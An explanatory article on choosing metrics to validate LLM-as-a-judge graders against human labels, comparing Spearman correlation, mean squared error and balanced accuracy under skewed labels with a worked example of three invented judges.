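# Choosing metrics for validating automatic judges: Spearman correlation, mean squared error and balanced accuracy when labels are skewed

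## What it means to validate an automatic judge

An automatic judge is a program that grades an AI system's output in place of a person. The output may be a translation, a summary, a reply to a customer or the complete record of a software agent's work. Older judges such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an output shares with a reference text, which is fast and cheap but misses much of what makes an answer good. Today the judge is usually a large language model given the output and instructions for grading it. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly as using language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences.

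Developers use automatic judges mainly because they cost less than human graders. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes expert human graders as the gold standard for quality, but expensive and slow. A judge can grade thousands of outputs overnight, but it also makes mistakes, which affect every decision based on its grades. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) therefore argues that a judge should be trusted only after validation, in which developers run it on outputs that people have already graded and compare the two sets of grades.

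The comparison has to be summarized in a number, and there are many measures to choose from. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, write that there is no agreed standard for how high such a number must be before a judge may replace people. A more basic difficulty is that two measures can rank the same judges differently on the same human labels, most often when those labels cluster at one score or in one class. Three measures show the problem well: Spearman correlation, which compares orderings; mean squared error, which compares the scores themselves; and balanced accuracy, which compares yes-or-no decisions.

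### What a judge produces

The simplest thing a judge can return is a verdict, such as yes or no, pass or fail, or safe or unsafe. In one of Gu and colleagues' sample prompts, the judge must decide whether an article supports a certain sentence and can answer only "Yes" or "No". Other judges return a score, perhaps from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), another survey, calls scoring the most widely adopted format. A judge can also compare two outputs and return a preference, with or without the option of a tie.

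Pairwise comparison and single-answer grading both have drawbacks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on language-model judges, points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing every pair soon becomes impractical. Grading each answer separately avoids this, but it may miss subtle differences between two answers, and scores tend to shift more than preferences do when the judge's underlying model is replaced.

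Scores and verdicts can be converted into each other. A cutoff turns a score into a verdict, and the choice of cutoff is partly arbitrary. For example, Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, applied two cutoffs to the penalty points that human annotators had given each segment of a translation. Under the first, a segment counted as error-free only if it had no errors at all, while the second allowed a few minor ones. Some judges do the reverse, answering a checklist of yes-or-no questions and adding up the answers to get a rating.

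Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on language-model judges and found that they tend to report correlations when the judge gives scores, and accuracy, agreement or similar figures when it gives verdicts or preferences. But a team that has scores from 1 to 5 and will act only on whether a response is acceptable could validate the judge as either a scorer or a classifier, and the two validations may not agree.

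Skewed labels are mainly a problem for judges that grade one output at a time. As Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) observe in *Balanced Accuracy*, head-to-head comparison naturally produces balanced labels, so plain accuracy works well enough there.

### The golden set and its skew

A golden set is the collection of prompts, responses and human labels that a team uses to validate its judge. Collot and colleagues distinguish it from a benchmark, which contains the prompts that developers give to the systems they want to compare.

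Human labels are only a proxy for the truth. Garland and Berger define a gold standard as the best benchmark available under reasonable conditions. Calderon and colleagues approximate it with the combined answers of several annotators, because experts are expensive and often unavailable. Even experts disagree with each other, so no judge could agree with all of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 71 to 77% agreement among the clinicians who rated the chatbot's replies on mental health.

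Ideally, a golden set would contain about as many bad outputs as good ones, but it rarely does, partly because the systems under test are good. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that tests that guard against backsliding have a pass rate of nearly 100%, and describes how harder tests join that group once a system has mastered them. Labels for outputs from such tests will mostly be top marks. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of explanations in chemistry, quality ratings cluster in the upper part of a five-point scale, and the judge's average rating for meaningfulness is 4.447. Harder tasks spread the results out. On *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that read images and operate software tools, the most successful model completed 48.8% of the scenarios.

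The other main reason is that violations are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain roughly one of the first kind and five of the second, and the model may have answered some or all of them well. OpenAI therefore also tests on conversations its staff select as likely to draw out a bad response, and it warns that error rates on those conversations do not represent ordinary traffic. Selecting conversations this way can fill a golden set with bad cases, but the share of bad cases in the set then can't be used to estimate their share in ordinary traffic.

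A team also can't easily correct the imbalance afterwards. Collot and colleagues note that labels are unknown until someone has paid for them. Discarding surplus good cases therefore wastes labels, while duplicating bad ones makes the set's composition artificial.

Some of the skew comes from the annotators. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) re-examined English-Russian translations from the 2024 round of WMT, the yearly conference on machine translation. The WMT annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked an average of 0.65 errors in it. Professional translators, working without time pressure and under a more detailed scheme, took 6.31 minutes and marked 4.66. The scheme could explain part of that gap, but a control group that followed almost the same procedure as the WMT annotators, with stricter language requirements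 and some extra examples in its guidelines, still found 3.34 errors per segment. On a scale of 0 to 100, the WMT annotators' averages for the eight sets of translations ran from 78 to 90, and the control group's from 63 to 76. High scores can therefore result from hurried annotation as well as from good translations, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

The class of interest can also be the majority. In one set of Chinese-English translations that Garland and Berger used, 799 of 1,177 segments contained at least one error under the strict cutoff. One golden set can contain both kinds of skew. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) audits models that handle images and text. For the audit, three experts labelled 200 trials on several questions. They recorded a refusal in 5.2% of cases, or about ten trials, which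 is a small sample for testing whether a judge can recognise refusals. On a question about language, 99.3% of the labels fell on one side.

Judges also bunch their scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested several models on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, scoring each response separately. The chosen responses often got more than 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones only slightly less. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the chosen response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and InternLM2.5 20B in 16.9%, with frequent ties. A validation may therefore have to compare two lists of numbers that both consist mostly of the same few values.

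### What the judge is for

Which errors matter depends on what the judge is used for. Developers often want a rate or an average, such as the share of responses that break a safety policy or the mean helpfulness of a new model. Individual verdicts hardly matter for this, and opposite mistakes cancel, so a judge that misses ten violations and raises ten false alarms still gets the total exactly right. But when the rate is tiny, small differences in measurement can change the reported figure a lot, as OpenAI says of its own estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a judge's verdicts as the truth and instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate.

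Ranking systems is a different task, though it often starts from the same rates. A developer wants to know whether version two is better than version one, and Collot and colleagues mention release decisions among the things that depend on the answer. A judge can get every system's rate wrong and still rank the systems correctly if it distorts all the rates in much the same way.

A judge may also have to pick the best of several answers to a single prompt. It then has to compare only those answers. Being able to tell a good answer to one prompt from a bad answer to another doesn't help, so it matters whether we compute a measure over the whole golden set or separately for each prompt.

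Sometimes the purpose is to find the rare bad cases so that a person can look at them. Garland and Berger explain that in translation work, a correct alarm sends a faulty segment to someone who can repair it, while a false alarm wastes labour on a segment that needed no repair. Even an excellent judge can raise more false alarms than correct ones. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, then among 10,000 people it will probably flag the one who is sick, along with about a hundred who are not.

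### Three measures

Spearman correlation looks only at order. One replaces every human score by its rank among the human scores and every judge score by its rank among the judge scores, giving tied items the average of the ranks they occupy. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks is the result:

Spearman = covariance of the ranks / (standard deviation of human ranks × standard deviation of judge ranks)

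Spearman correlation runs from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for the same order. If a judge gives everything the same score, its ranks have a standard deviation of zero and the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by that standard deviation. Rao and Callison-Burch advise marking such a case as not available rather than silently recording it as zero.

Mean squared error (MSE) looks at the scores themselves. With h for the human score of an item, j for the judge's score and n for the number of items,

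MSE = (1/n) × Σ (j − h)²

A perfect judge has an MSE of 0. On a scale from 1 to 5, the worst possible MSE is 16. Because errors are squared, one error of two points counts as much as four errors of one point.

Balanced accuracy is calculated from binary verdicts, so a cutoff must first convert scores into them. The verdicts are then counted in a two-by-two confusion table, where "positive" means the thing being looked for, here a bad response.

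| | Judge: bad | Judge: good |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: bad** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Human: good** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The true-positive rate is the share of bad responses that the judge flags, TP / (TP + FN). The true-negative rate is the share of good responses that it passes, TN / (TN + FP). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, weighted equally regardless of how many responses are in each class. Youden's J, an older statistic from medical testing, gives the same information on a different scale.

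### Three judges and 100 responses

An invented example shows how much these measures can disagree. People have scored 100 responses from 1 to 5, and 80 of the responses got a 5. Judge A gives every response a 5. Judge B scores each response one point below the human score, but never below 1. Judge C gives a 4 to half of the responses that people scored 5, and matches the human score on all the others.

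| Human score | Number of responses | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 5 | 4 | 5 for 40 of them, 4 for the other 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A response counts as bad if its score is 3 or lower, whether the score comes from a person or a judge. Ten responses are bad and 90 are good according to the human scores.

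Judge A is off by one point on ten responses, by two on five, by three on three and by four on two. The squares add up to 10 + 20 + 27 + 32 = 89, which gives an MSE of 0.89. Judge B catches all ten bad responses, but it also gives a 3 to the ten responses that people scored 4, and so condemns them too. Its true-positive rate is 1 and its true-negative rate 80/90, for a balanced accuracy of 0.94. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

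| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (higher is better) | undefined | 0.9999 | 0.60 |
| MSE (lower is better) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

B ranks first by Spearman correlation, with a nearly perfect result, and C is far behind. MSE puts B last, behind even A, whose scores anyone could produce without reading the responses. Balanced accuracy puts C first, B close behind and A at chance level. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, would not distinguish A from B, because each gets 90 of the 100 right.

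## Rank correlation when many scores are tied

Judge B got 98 of the 100 scores in the example wrong, yet its Spearman correlation was far higher than that of Judge C, which matched the human scores on 60. This matters because many validations use rank correlation. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), which compared a judge's ratings with those of 16 practising managers, calls it the dominant approach in work on language-model judges.

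### Working out Judge C's correlation

We rank the 100 responses from worst to best by human score, giving tied responses the average of the places they occupy. The two responses with a 1 occupy places 1 and 2, so each gets rank 1.5. The three with a 2 occupy places 3 to 5 and get rank 4, and so on up to the eighty with a 5, which occupy places 21 to 100 and get rank 60.5. We then rank the responses by the judge's scores in the same way. Judge C gave a 4 to fifty responses (the ten that people scored 4 and half of those they scored 5), and these share places 11 to 60. The average rank is 50.5 for both the human scores and the judge's scores.

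| Score | Human: number | Average rank | Distance from 50.5 | Judge C: number | Average rank | Distance from 50.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −49 | 2 | 1.5 | −49 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −46.5 | 3 | 4 | −46.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | −42.5 | 5 | 8 | −42.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 15.5 | −35 | 50 | 35.5 | −15 |
| 5 | 80 | 60.5 | +10 | 40 | 80.5 | +30 |

Squaring the distances and adding them up over all 100 responses gives 40,570 for the human ranks and 67,570 for the judge's. For the top half of the formula, multiply each response's human distance by its judge distance. The ten responses with a 3 or lower contribute 20,320 and the ten human 4s contribute 5,250. The forty 5s that Judge C left alone add 12,000, while the forty that it marked down subtract 6,000. The total is 31,570, and so

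Spearman = 31,570 / √(40,570 × 67,570) = 0.60

Many textbooks give a shortcut, 1 − 6Σd² / (n³ − n), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is correct only when there are no ties. Here it would give 0.73 for Judge C and 0.76 for Judge A, which scored every item 5.

The name "Spearman's rho" can refer to different statistics. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) uses it for a version that divides by the spread the ranks would have without ties, and uses "grade correlation" for the tie-corrected version worked out above. On the uncorrected version, Judge C gets 0.38, and a judge that copied every human score would get only 0.49. Published figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version.

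### Why one split costs so much

Judge C's only error was to give half of the best responses a 4. The two halves differ by one point in score but by 45 places in rank, with one at 35.5 and the other at 80.5. Scores of 1 and 3 are only 6.5 places apart. The distance in rank between two scores depends on how many responses lie between them, so when most responses have the same label, the largest distances appear where a judge splits that group.

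The loss has two parts. If Judge C had given those forty responses a 4.5, they would have stayed above the responses that people scored 4. Judge C would then never have scored a worse response equal to or higher than a better one, but its correlation would still have been only 0.75. The further drop to 0.60 comes from giving the forty responses the same score as those that people scored 4.

A judge with very fine scores does worse than 0.75 even if its ordering is flawless. If no two of its scores are equal, and every response that people rated higher also gets a higher score from the judge, the correlation is

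highest Spearman for a judge without ties = √(1 − Σp³)

where p is the share of human labels at each score. This follows from the tie correction that Pohle and colleagues give. With human labels spread evenly over a five-point scale the limit is 0.98. With the labels in the example it is 0.70.

The judge may even be right to score the eighty 5s differently, since some may be better than others in ways the five-point scale was too coarse for people to record. Spearman correlation can't distinguish a judge whose scores reflect real differences within this group from one that adds random noise, because the human labels there are all the same.

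Subtracting one point from every score doesn't change the ranks, so Judge B's harshness has almost no effect on its Spearman correlation. The correlation is slightly below 1 because Judge B couldn't score below 1, so it gave a 1 to responses that humans had scored either 1 or 2.

Mistakes among the rare bad responses also barely lower the Spearman correlation. Suppose a fourth judge agrees with people on every 4 and 5 but reverses the scores of the ten bad responses, giving the worst a 3 and the mildest a 1. Its correlation is still 0.997, because those ten responses stay within the lowest ten places. Yet this judge is useless for sending the most dangerous outputs to a reviewer first, a task Judge C does perfectly.

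Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, tested automatic measures of how well a generated image fits its prompt by checking whether each measure's scores fell as the number of errors in the images rose. Suppose four images have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors. Scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a perfect correlation of −1. Scores of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 order the images equally well, but the correlation is only −0.95 when tied images are given their average rank. Saxon and colleagues conclude that their ordering test systematically disadvantages measures with continuous scores against those that can return only a few values. The same bias affects comparisons between a judge that answers from 1 to 5 and one that answers from 0 to 100.

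The effect of ties is larger and less predictable in small samples. For this reason, *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which validates judges of Russian-language models against expert ratings, computes Spearman correlation for each model and task type instead of for each criterion. Ties lower and destabilise the estimate when a judge agrees with the expert on the order but has its ties in different places. The paper warns that this happens even when the judge agrees perfectly with the expert, which is too strong if perfect agreement means identical scores, because two identical lists always correlate at 1 unless they are constant.

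### Constant and nearly constant scores

When one list is constant and the correlation is undefined, Rao and Callison-Burch mark the result as not available. Saxon and colleagues instead set it to 0, reasoning that a measure which gives every image the same score shows no relationship with the number of errors. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, a study of measures for machine translation, object that a 0 also penalises a judge for giving equal scores to outputs that people scored equally.

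The objection is a good one, and it is a reason to treat constant judge scores and constant human labels differently. When the judge gives every output the same score but the human labels vary, the judge has failed to order the outputs, and a correlation of 0 is fair. When the human labels are all the same, they can't show whether the judge orders outputs well, and a 0 would penalize the judge for a limitation of the golden set. Leaving such cases out of an average also causes problems, which are better discussed with the re-analyses of translation data.

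Scores that are almost constant are more dangerous, because software returns a correlation without a warning. An appendix to Calderon and colleagues' paper on the Alternative Annotator Test gives an example from SummEval, a dataset that contains expert ratings of news summaries. For ratings of whether a summary is consistent with its article, 89% of the majority ratings are a 5, so a rater who always answers 5 has an accuracy of 0.89. For a rater of this kind, the paper reports a Pearson correlation of −0.03 and a Spearman correlation of −0.04.

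When many scores are tied, a single rating can determine whether a rater's Spearman correlation suggests no skill or moderate skill. Suppose a rater scores 100 summaries with those majority ratings, giving 99 of them a 5 and one a 4. If the 4 goes to a summary that the majority scored 5, Spearman is −0.04. If it goes to one of the two summaries that the majority scored 1, Spearman is 0.31, while accuracy rises only from 0.88 to 0.89.

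This also happened with a real model. Mistral-v3 had a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 on SummEval, yet it scored best on Calderon and colleagues' own measure, the estimated probability that a model's label is as good as a random annotator's or better. On consistency it scored 0.87, against about 0.45 for other models, because it was the only one to give 5s about as often as people did. The others gave 5s about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues count matching the human share of 5s as a kind of alignment that correlations miss, which is right if the judge's job is to report an average. But a judge can match that share without identifying a single inconsistent summary, and they acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass their test.

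Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its label is:

weight of an item = number of items / number of items with the same majority label

In a set of 100 summaries with the ratings above, each 5 gets a weight of about 1.1, each 2 about 14, and each 1 or 3 gets 50, so every score that occurs has the same total weight. With these weights, the accuracy of a rater who always says 5 falls from 0.89 to 0.25, because the rater gets only one of the four scores right.

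Weighting makes the result less precise. Calderon and colleagues also adjust the sample size in their test, using (Σw)² / Σw² for weights w, which comes to about 14 for these 100 summaries. The weighted result depends mostly on eleven summaries, four of which carry half of all the weight.

### Kendall's tau-b and Pearson correlation

Kendall's tau-b, another common rank correlation, works with pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if the judge and the people put the same response ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. With C and D for the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, H for pairs that only the people tied and J for pairs that only the judge tied,

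tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + H) × (C + D + J))

Tau-b leaves out pairs that both the judge and people tied. In the running example there are 4,950 pairs. Judge C orders 1,331 of them correctly and none incorrectly. It separates 1,600 pairs that people tied, and it ties 400 that people separated. Tau-b is therefore 1,331 / √(2,931 × 1,731), or 0.59. Switching from Spearman to tau-b does not protect a judge from a lower score when it splits the largest tied group.

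Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line. Here it treats Judge C more kindly:

| | Judge B | Judge C | Judge that reverses the ten bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.9999 | 0.60 | 0.997 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.998 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Pearson | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Judge C loses less because a step from 5 to 4 now counts as one point, however many responses lie in between. The reversing judge loses more because a 1 and a 3 are now two points apart. Deutsch and colleagues describe Spearman as a compromise. In their illustration, it favours a noisy measure that follows a straight line overall, as Pearson does, and a perfectly ordered measure that follows a curve, as Kendall does.

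Pearson correlation is sensitive to outliers, and skew makes this problem worse. When Deutsch and colleagues added one extreme point to their noisy measure, Pearson rose to 0.99 while Kendall was 0.82. In a golden set full of 5s, the few low scores are the outliers. The ten bad responses in the running example account for 80% of the variance in the human scores, so Pearson correlation depends mainly on whether the judge also scores those ten low. For some purposes that is what one wants to know, but ten responses are a small sample.

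Tau-b also gives no credit for correctly predicting a tie. Deutsch and colleagues take six outputs that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One measure returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives different scores to six pairs that people tied. Their tau-b values are almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. Their Spearman correlations differ a little more, at 0.92 and 0.85. Deutsch and colleagues prefer a form of pairwise accuracy that counts a correctly predicted tie as a success, and they test it on translation data.

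Pohle and colleagues favour Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, (C − D) / (C + D), because it can always reach 1 when two variables rise together perfectly, whereas Spearman and tau-b reach 1 only if the ties coincide. Judge C's gamma is 1.00. But gamma ignores all pairs that the judge scores equally, so a judge that gave one terrible response a 1 and everything else a 5 could also get 1.00. This makes gamma too lenient for choosing judges, but it is informative alongside Spearman, because a gamma near 1 with a middling Spearman means that the disagreement is almost all about ties.

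Some researchers report several of these figures. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) gives Spearman and tau-b but uses accuracy as its main measure. When both labels and verdicts are yes-or-no, Pearson, Spearman and tau-b all equal phi, so it doesn't matter which of them is reported.

### A narrow range of quality

Correlation also falls when the outputs in a golden set are similar in quality, even if no scores are tied and the judge's errors are no larger than on a more varied set. Statisticians call this range restriction. It is an old problem in personnel selection, where employers test all applicants but see the job performance only of those they hire. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of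 merit among the people it admitted.

Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with human scores over a wide range of outputs. Differences in human score then account for 64% of the variance in the judge's scores (0.8² = 0.64), and scatter accounts for the other 36%. If the human scores in another set have half the standard deviation, the explained variance falls to a quarter, from 64 parts to 16, while the scatter stays at 36 parts. The correlation is then √(16/52), or about 0.55.

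The standard correction, which bears the name of the psychologist Robert Thorndike, runs this calculation backwards. With r for the correlation in the narrow set and U for the standard deviation of human scores in the wide set divided by that in the narrow set,

corrected correlation = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

For r = 0.555 and U = 2, this gives 0.8. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes a simpler rule, which doubles the correlation when the spread has been halved. That is close enough for small correlations, but here it would give 1.11, and a correlation can't exceed 1.

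The formula assumes that the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the human scores and scatter around that line equally widely at every level. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* reports that in psychometrics, corrected correlations tend to be less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail. It also reports that the formulas had not been studied for outcomes with only two values.

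Equal scatter is unlikely when human scores are concentrated at the top of a short scale, so the correction can be inaccurate. Judge C, for example, makes errors only on responses that people scored 5. If it still marked down half of the 5s on a golden set with twenty responses at each of the five scores, its Pearson correlation would be 0.98 instead of 0.84, whereas the formula predicts 0.93. Its Spearman correlation would rise more, from 0.60 to 0.98, because the group of 5s that it splits would be much smaller.

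A change in the golden set can therefore look like a change in the judge. If a team replaces its old outputs with those of a better model, most of the bad ones disappear, and the judge's correlation may drop even though it grades as well as before. For the same reason, correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 from two different golden sets are weak evidence of which judge is better. Testing two judges on the same set gives them the same range, though the one with finer scores still loses more to ties. A team that corrects for range should also report the uncorrected correlation and state which wider collection of outputs the correction refers to. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* identifies the choice of that reference population as the main difficulty, and few primary studies in its field report the spreads that the correction needs.

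### Noise in the human labels

Even a perfect judge would not correlate perfectly with imperfect labels. The reliability of a set of labels is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the outputs, with annotators' inconsistency making up the rest. If the noise is random,

observed correlation = correlation with true quality × √(reliability of the labels)

A judge that measured true quality exactly would get 0.89 against labels with a reliability of 0.80. (The formula is for Pearson correlation and is only a guide for Spearman.)

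Narrow range and noisy labels make each other worse. Annotators who disagree by about half a point do little harm when the outputs run from terrible to excellent, but the same half point can swamp the differences among outputs that are all fairly good. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses a formula that puts a number on this. With u for the standard deviation in the narrow set divided by that in the wide set,

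reliability in the wide set = 1 − u² × (1 − reliability in the narrow set)

If the labels have a reliability of 0.80 over a wide range and a narrower set has half the spread, reliability on the narrower set is 0.20, and the best attainable correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.45. A judge with a correlation of 0.4 on that set might be close to as good as the labels allow.

Averaging several annotators' labels raises the limit on the correlation again, because independent errors partly cancel. If one annotator's labels have a reliability of 0.20, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.43 for the mean of three annotators and 0.80 for the mean of sixteen. The corresponding limits on the correlation are 0.65 and 0.89.

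Label noise can also make a judge look better on some dimensions of quality than on others. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether models favour their own outputs, measured tie-corrected Spearman correlations on several dimensions. The correlations were higher where the human annotators agreed more with each other, such as on completeness and helpfulness (both above 0.4). *Play Favorites* infers that people and models find the same dimensions hard. That may be true, but noisier labels would produce this pattern even if the judge were equally good on every dimension.

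The limit holds only if the annotators' errors are independent of the judge's. If both overrate long answers, for instance, the shared bias raises the correlation, possibly above what a perfect judge would get. A judge that exceeds the limit is therefore not necessarily more accurate than the annotators.

### How uncertain the correlation is

A common approximate 95% interval for Spearman correlation uses the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the estimate's distribution is closer to a normal curve. With r for the correlation and n for the number of items,

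1. compute z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r));
2. take z ± 1.96 × √(1.06 / (n − 3));
3. turn both ends back into correlations with (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1).

For Judge C, with r = 0.60 and n = 100, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.72. With 40 items it would run from 0.35 to 0.77. The managers in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* rated 40 observations, but these came from ten items with four ratings each. Ratings of the same item are probably related, which would make the formula's interval too narrow.

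The number 1.06 comes from work on normally distributed data without ties, and Pohle and colleagues consider approximations of this kind inaccurate. They derive a variance that allows for ties. They show that in a test for any association, tie-corrected Spearman has the same large-sample variance with ties as without. But ties can affect the variance when the true correlation is not zero, as should be the case for a judge worth validating.

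When scores are tied, the error in the 1.06 approximation depends on the data. *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman's Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support* (Ornstein and Lyhagen, 2016) derives the variance for variables with a few categories and applies it to four real tables with two to four categories on each side. Compared with those results, the approximation gives standard errors from 8% too small to 69% too large. It happens to work well for Judge C, where allowing for ties changes the interval only from 0.46–0.72 to 0.47–0.71.

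In that calculation, the ten responses that people scored 3 or lower contribute 82% of the variance of Judge C's correlation. Labelling another hundred responses would reduce this uncertainty mainly by adding ten or so low-scoring ones.

A bootstrap is the safer general method. It draws a few thousand new sets from the golden set at random, each the same size as the original and with repetition allowed, and computes the correlation in each to see how much it varies. Ornstein and Lyhagen simulated pairs of five-category variables, one of which had half its values in a single category. Tests based on the bootstrap rejected the true correlation in 5.3% of samples of 100 observations, close to the intended 5%.

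They also tried the variance implied by a standard MATLAB function, which assumes no ties and no association, and report that tests using it rejected the true correlation in 62% of samples of 800. That figure is puzzling, because their simulated correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.030 at that size, while the assumption implies about 0.035, which should make intervals too wide and rejections too rare. In their example on smoking and lung function, the interval is indeed too wide, at 0.16 to 0.32 instead of 0.18 to 0.30. Whatever explains the 62%, a variance that assumes zero correlation is the wrong one to use for a judge whose scores correlate with the labels.

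Many golden sets have well over half their values in one category, and the bootstrap can fail when bad outputs are very rare. If only two of 100 labels differ from 5, about 13% of the resampled sets will contain neither of them, and the correlation is undefined for those sets because every label is 5.

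## Squared error when most scores are the same

In the running example, Judge B has a higher MSE than even Judge A, which gives every response a 5. Splitting the MSE into parts shows why.

### Where the error comes from

For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Applied to the errors j − h, this gives

MSE = (mean of j − mean of h)² + variance of (j − h)

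With s for the standard deviation of the human scores, t for that of the judge's scores and r for their Pearson correlation,

variance of (j − h) = s² + t² − 2rst = (t − s)² + 2st(1 − r)

and so

MSE = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)² + 2st(1 − r)

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, prove this identity in a study of how neural networks learn to predict numbers, and note that it holds for any source of predictions. For the three judges it gives:

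| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means, squared | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Difference between the standard deviations, squared | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Imperfect correlation, 2st(1 − r) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| MSE | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

Judge A's scores don't vary, so the second part of its squared error is the entire variance of the human scores. The third part is zero because t is zero.

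Almost all of Judge B's error is bias. Adding one point to each of its scores would cut its MSE from 0.98 to 0.02, and the remaining error comes from the two responses that people scored 1. Removing Judge C's average error of 0.4 points would only reduce its MSE to 0.24. B is therefore the worst of the three judges without correction and the best after a simple one. The corrected MSE is relevant only if the team will apply the correction, and the team should test the correction on labels other than those used to calculate it.

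The third part depends on both standard deviations. When most human scores are the same, s is small, and a judge can keep t small as well by giving nearly everything the same score. Poor correlation then adds very little to its MSE. Yan and colleagues found that during training on eight datasets, correlation stopped improving while MSE was still falling, because the predictions could still get closer to the targets in mean and spread. Similarly, when a team revises a judge's instructions, MSE may fall only because the judge now gives more 5s.

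### The direction of the errors

Squaring removes the sign of an error, so MSE doesn't show whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient. The signed bias, the average of j − h, shows the direction. It is +0.37 for Judge A, −0.98 for Judge B and −0.40 for Judge C.

*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports both bias and error for two language models that scored answers about people's intentions in first-person videos. On 300 answers that three people also scored from 0 to 100, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a mean absolute error of 9.8 points but a bias of only −0.4. The paper recommends the judge for aggregate evaluation but human judgment for ambiguous cases.

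A judge with a small overall bias can also have larger biases on some responses. DeepSeek's biases on the three kinds of question were −1.0, −1.1 and +1.0, which partly cancel. Judge A is a more serious case. It is exactly right on 80 responses and four points too high on the two worst, but its overall bias of +0.37 suggests mild leniency.

### The best constant guess

A judge that gives every response the same score c has an MSE of

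(c − mean of the human scores)² + variance of the human scores

A judge that gives every item the same score c has the lowest mean squared error when c is the mean of the human scores, and that error equals their variance. In the example, a judge that gave everything 4.63 would have an error of 0.75, lower than both A's and B's.

On these labels, an MSE of 0.70 is barely better than a constant guess, even though the worst possible value on this scale is 16. On a golden set with twenty responses at each of the five scores, the best constant guess is 3 and its MSE is 2, so an MSE of 0.70 would be evidence of skill. If instead 98 responses score 5 and two score 4, always answering 5 gives an MSE of 0.02. Pandit and Schuller (2019) warn in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error* that MSE can't be interpreted without comparing it with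 the size of the measurements.

### Dividing by the spread of the human scores

The simplest remedy is to divide the MSE by the variance of the human scores, so that the best constant guess gets 1. Judge A then gets 1.18, B 1.30 and C 0.53. An equivalent method is to divide the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE, by the standard deviation of the human scores.

*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that build web applications, uses the second form. It compares a language-model judge with human reviewers on 30 problems and reports an RMSE of 0.631 standard deviations, a bias of +0.036 and a Pearson correlation of 0.807. The judge's MSE was therefore about 40% of the variance of the human scores (0.631² ≈ 0.40).

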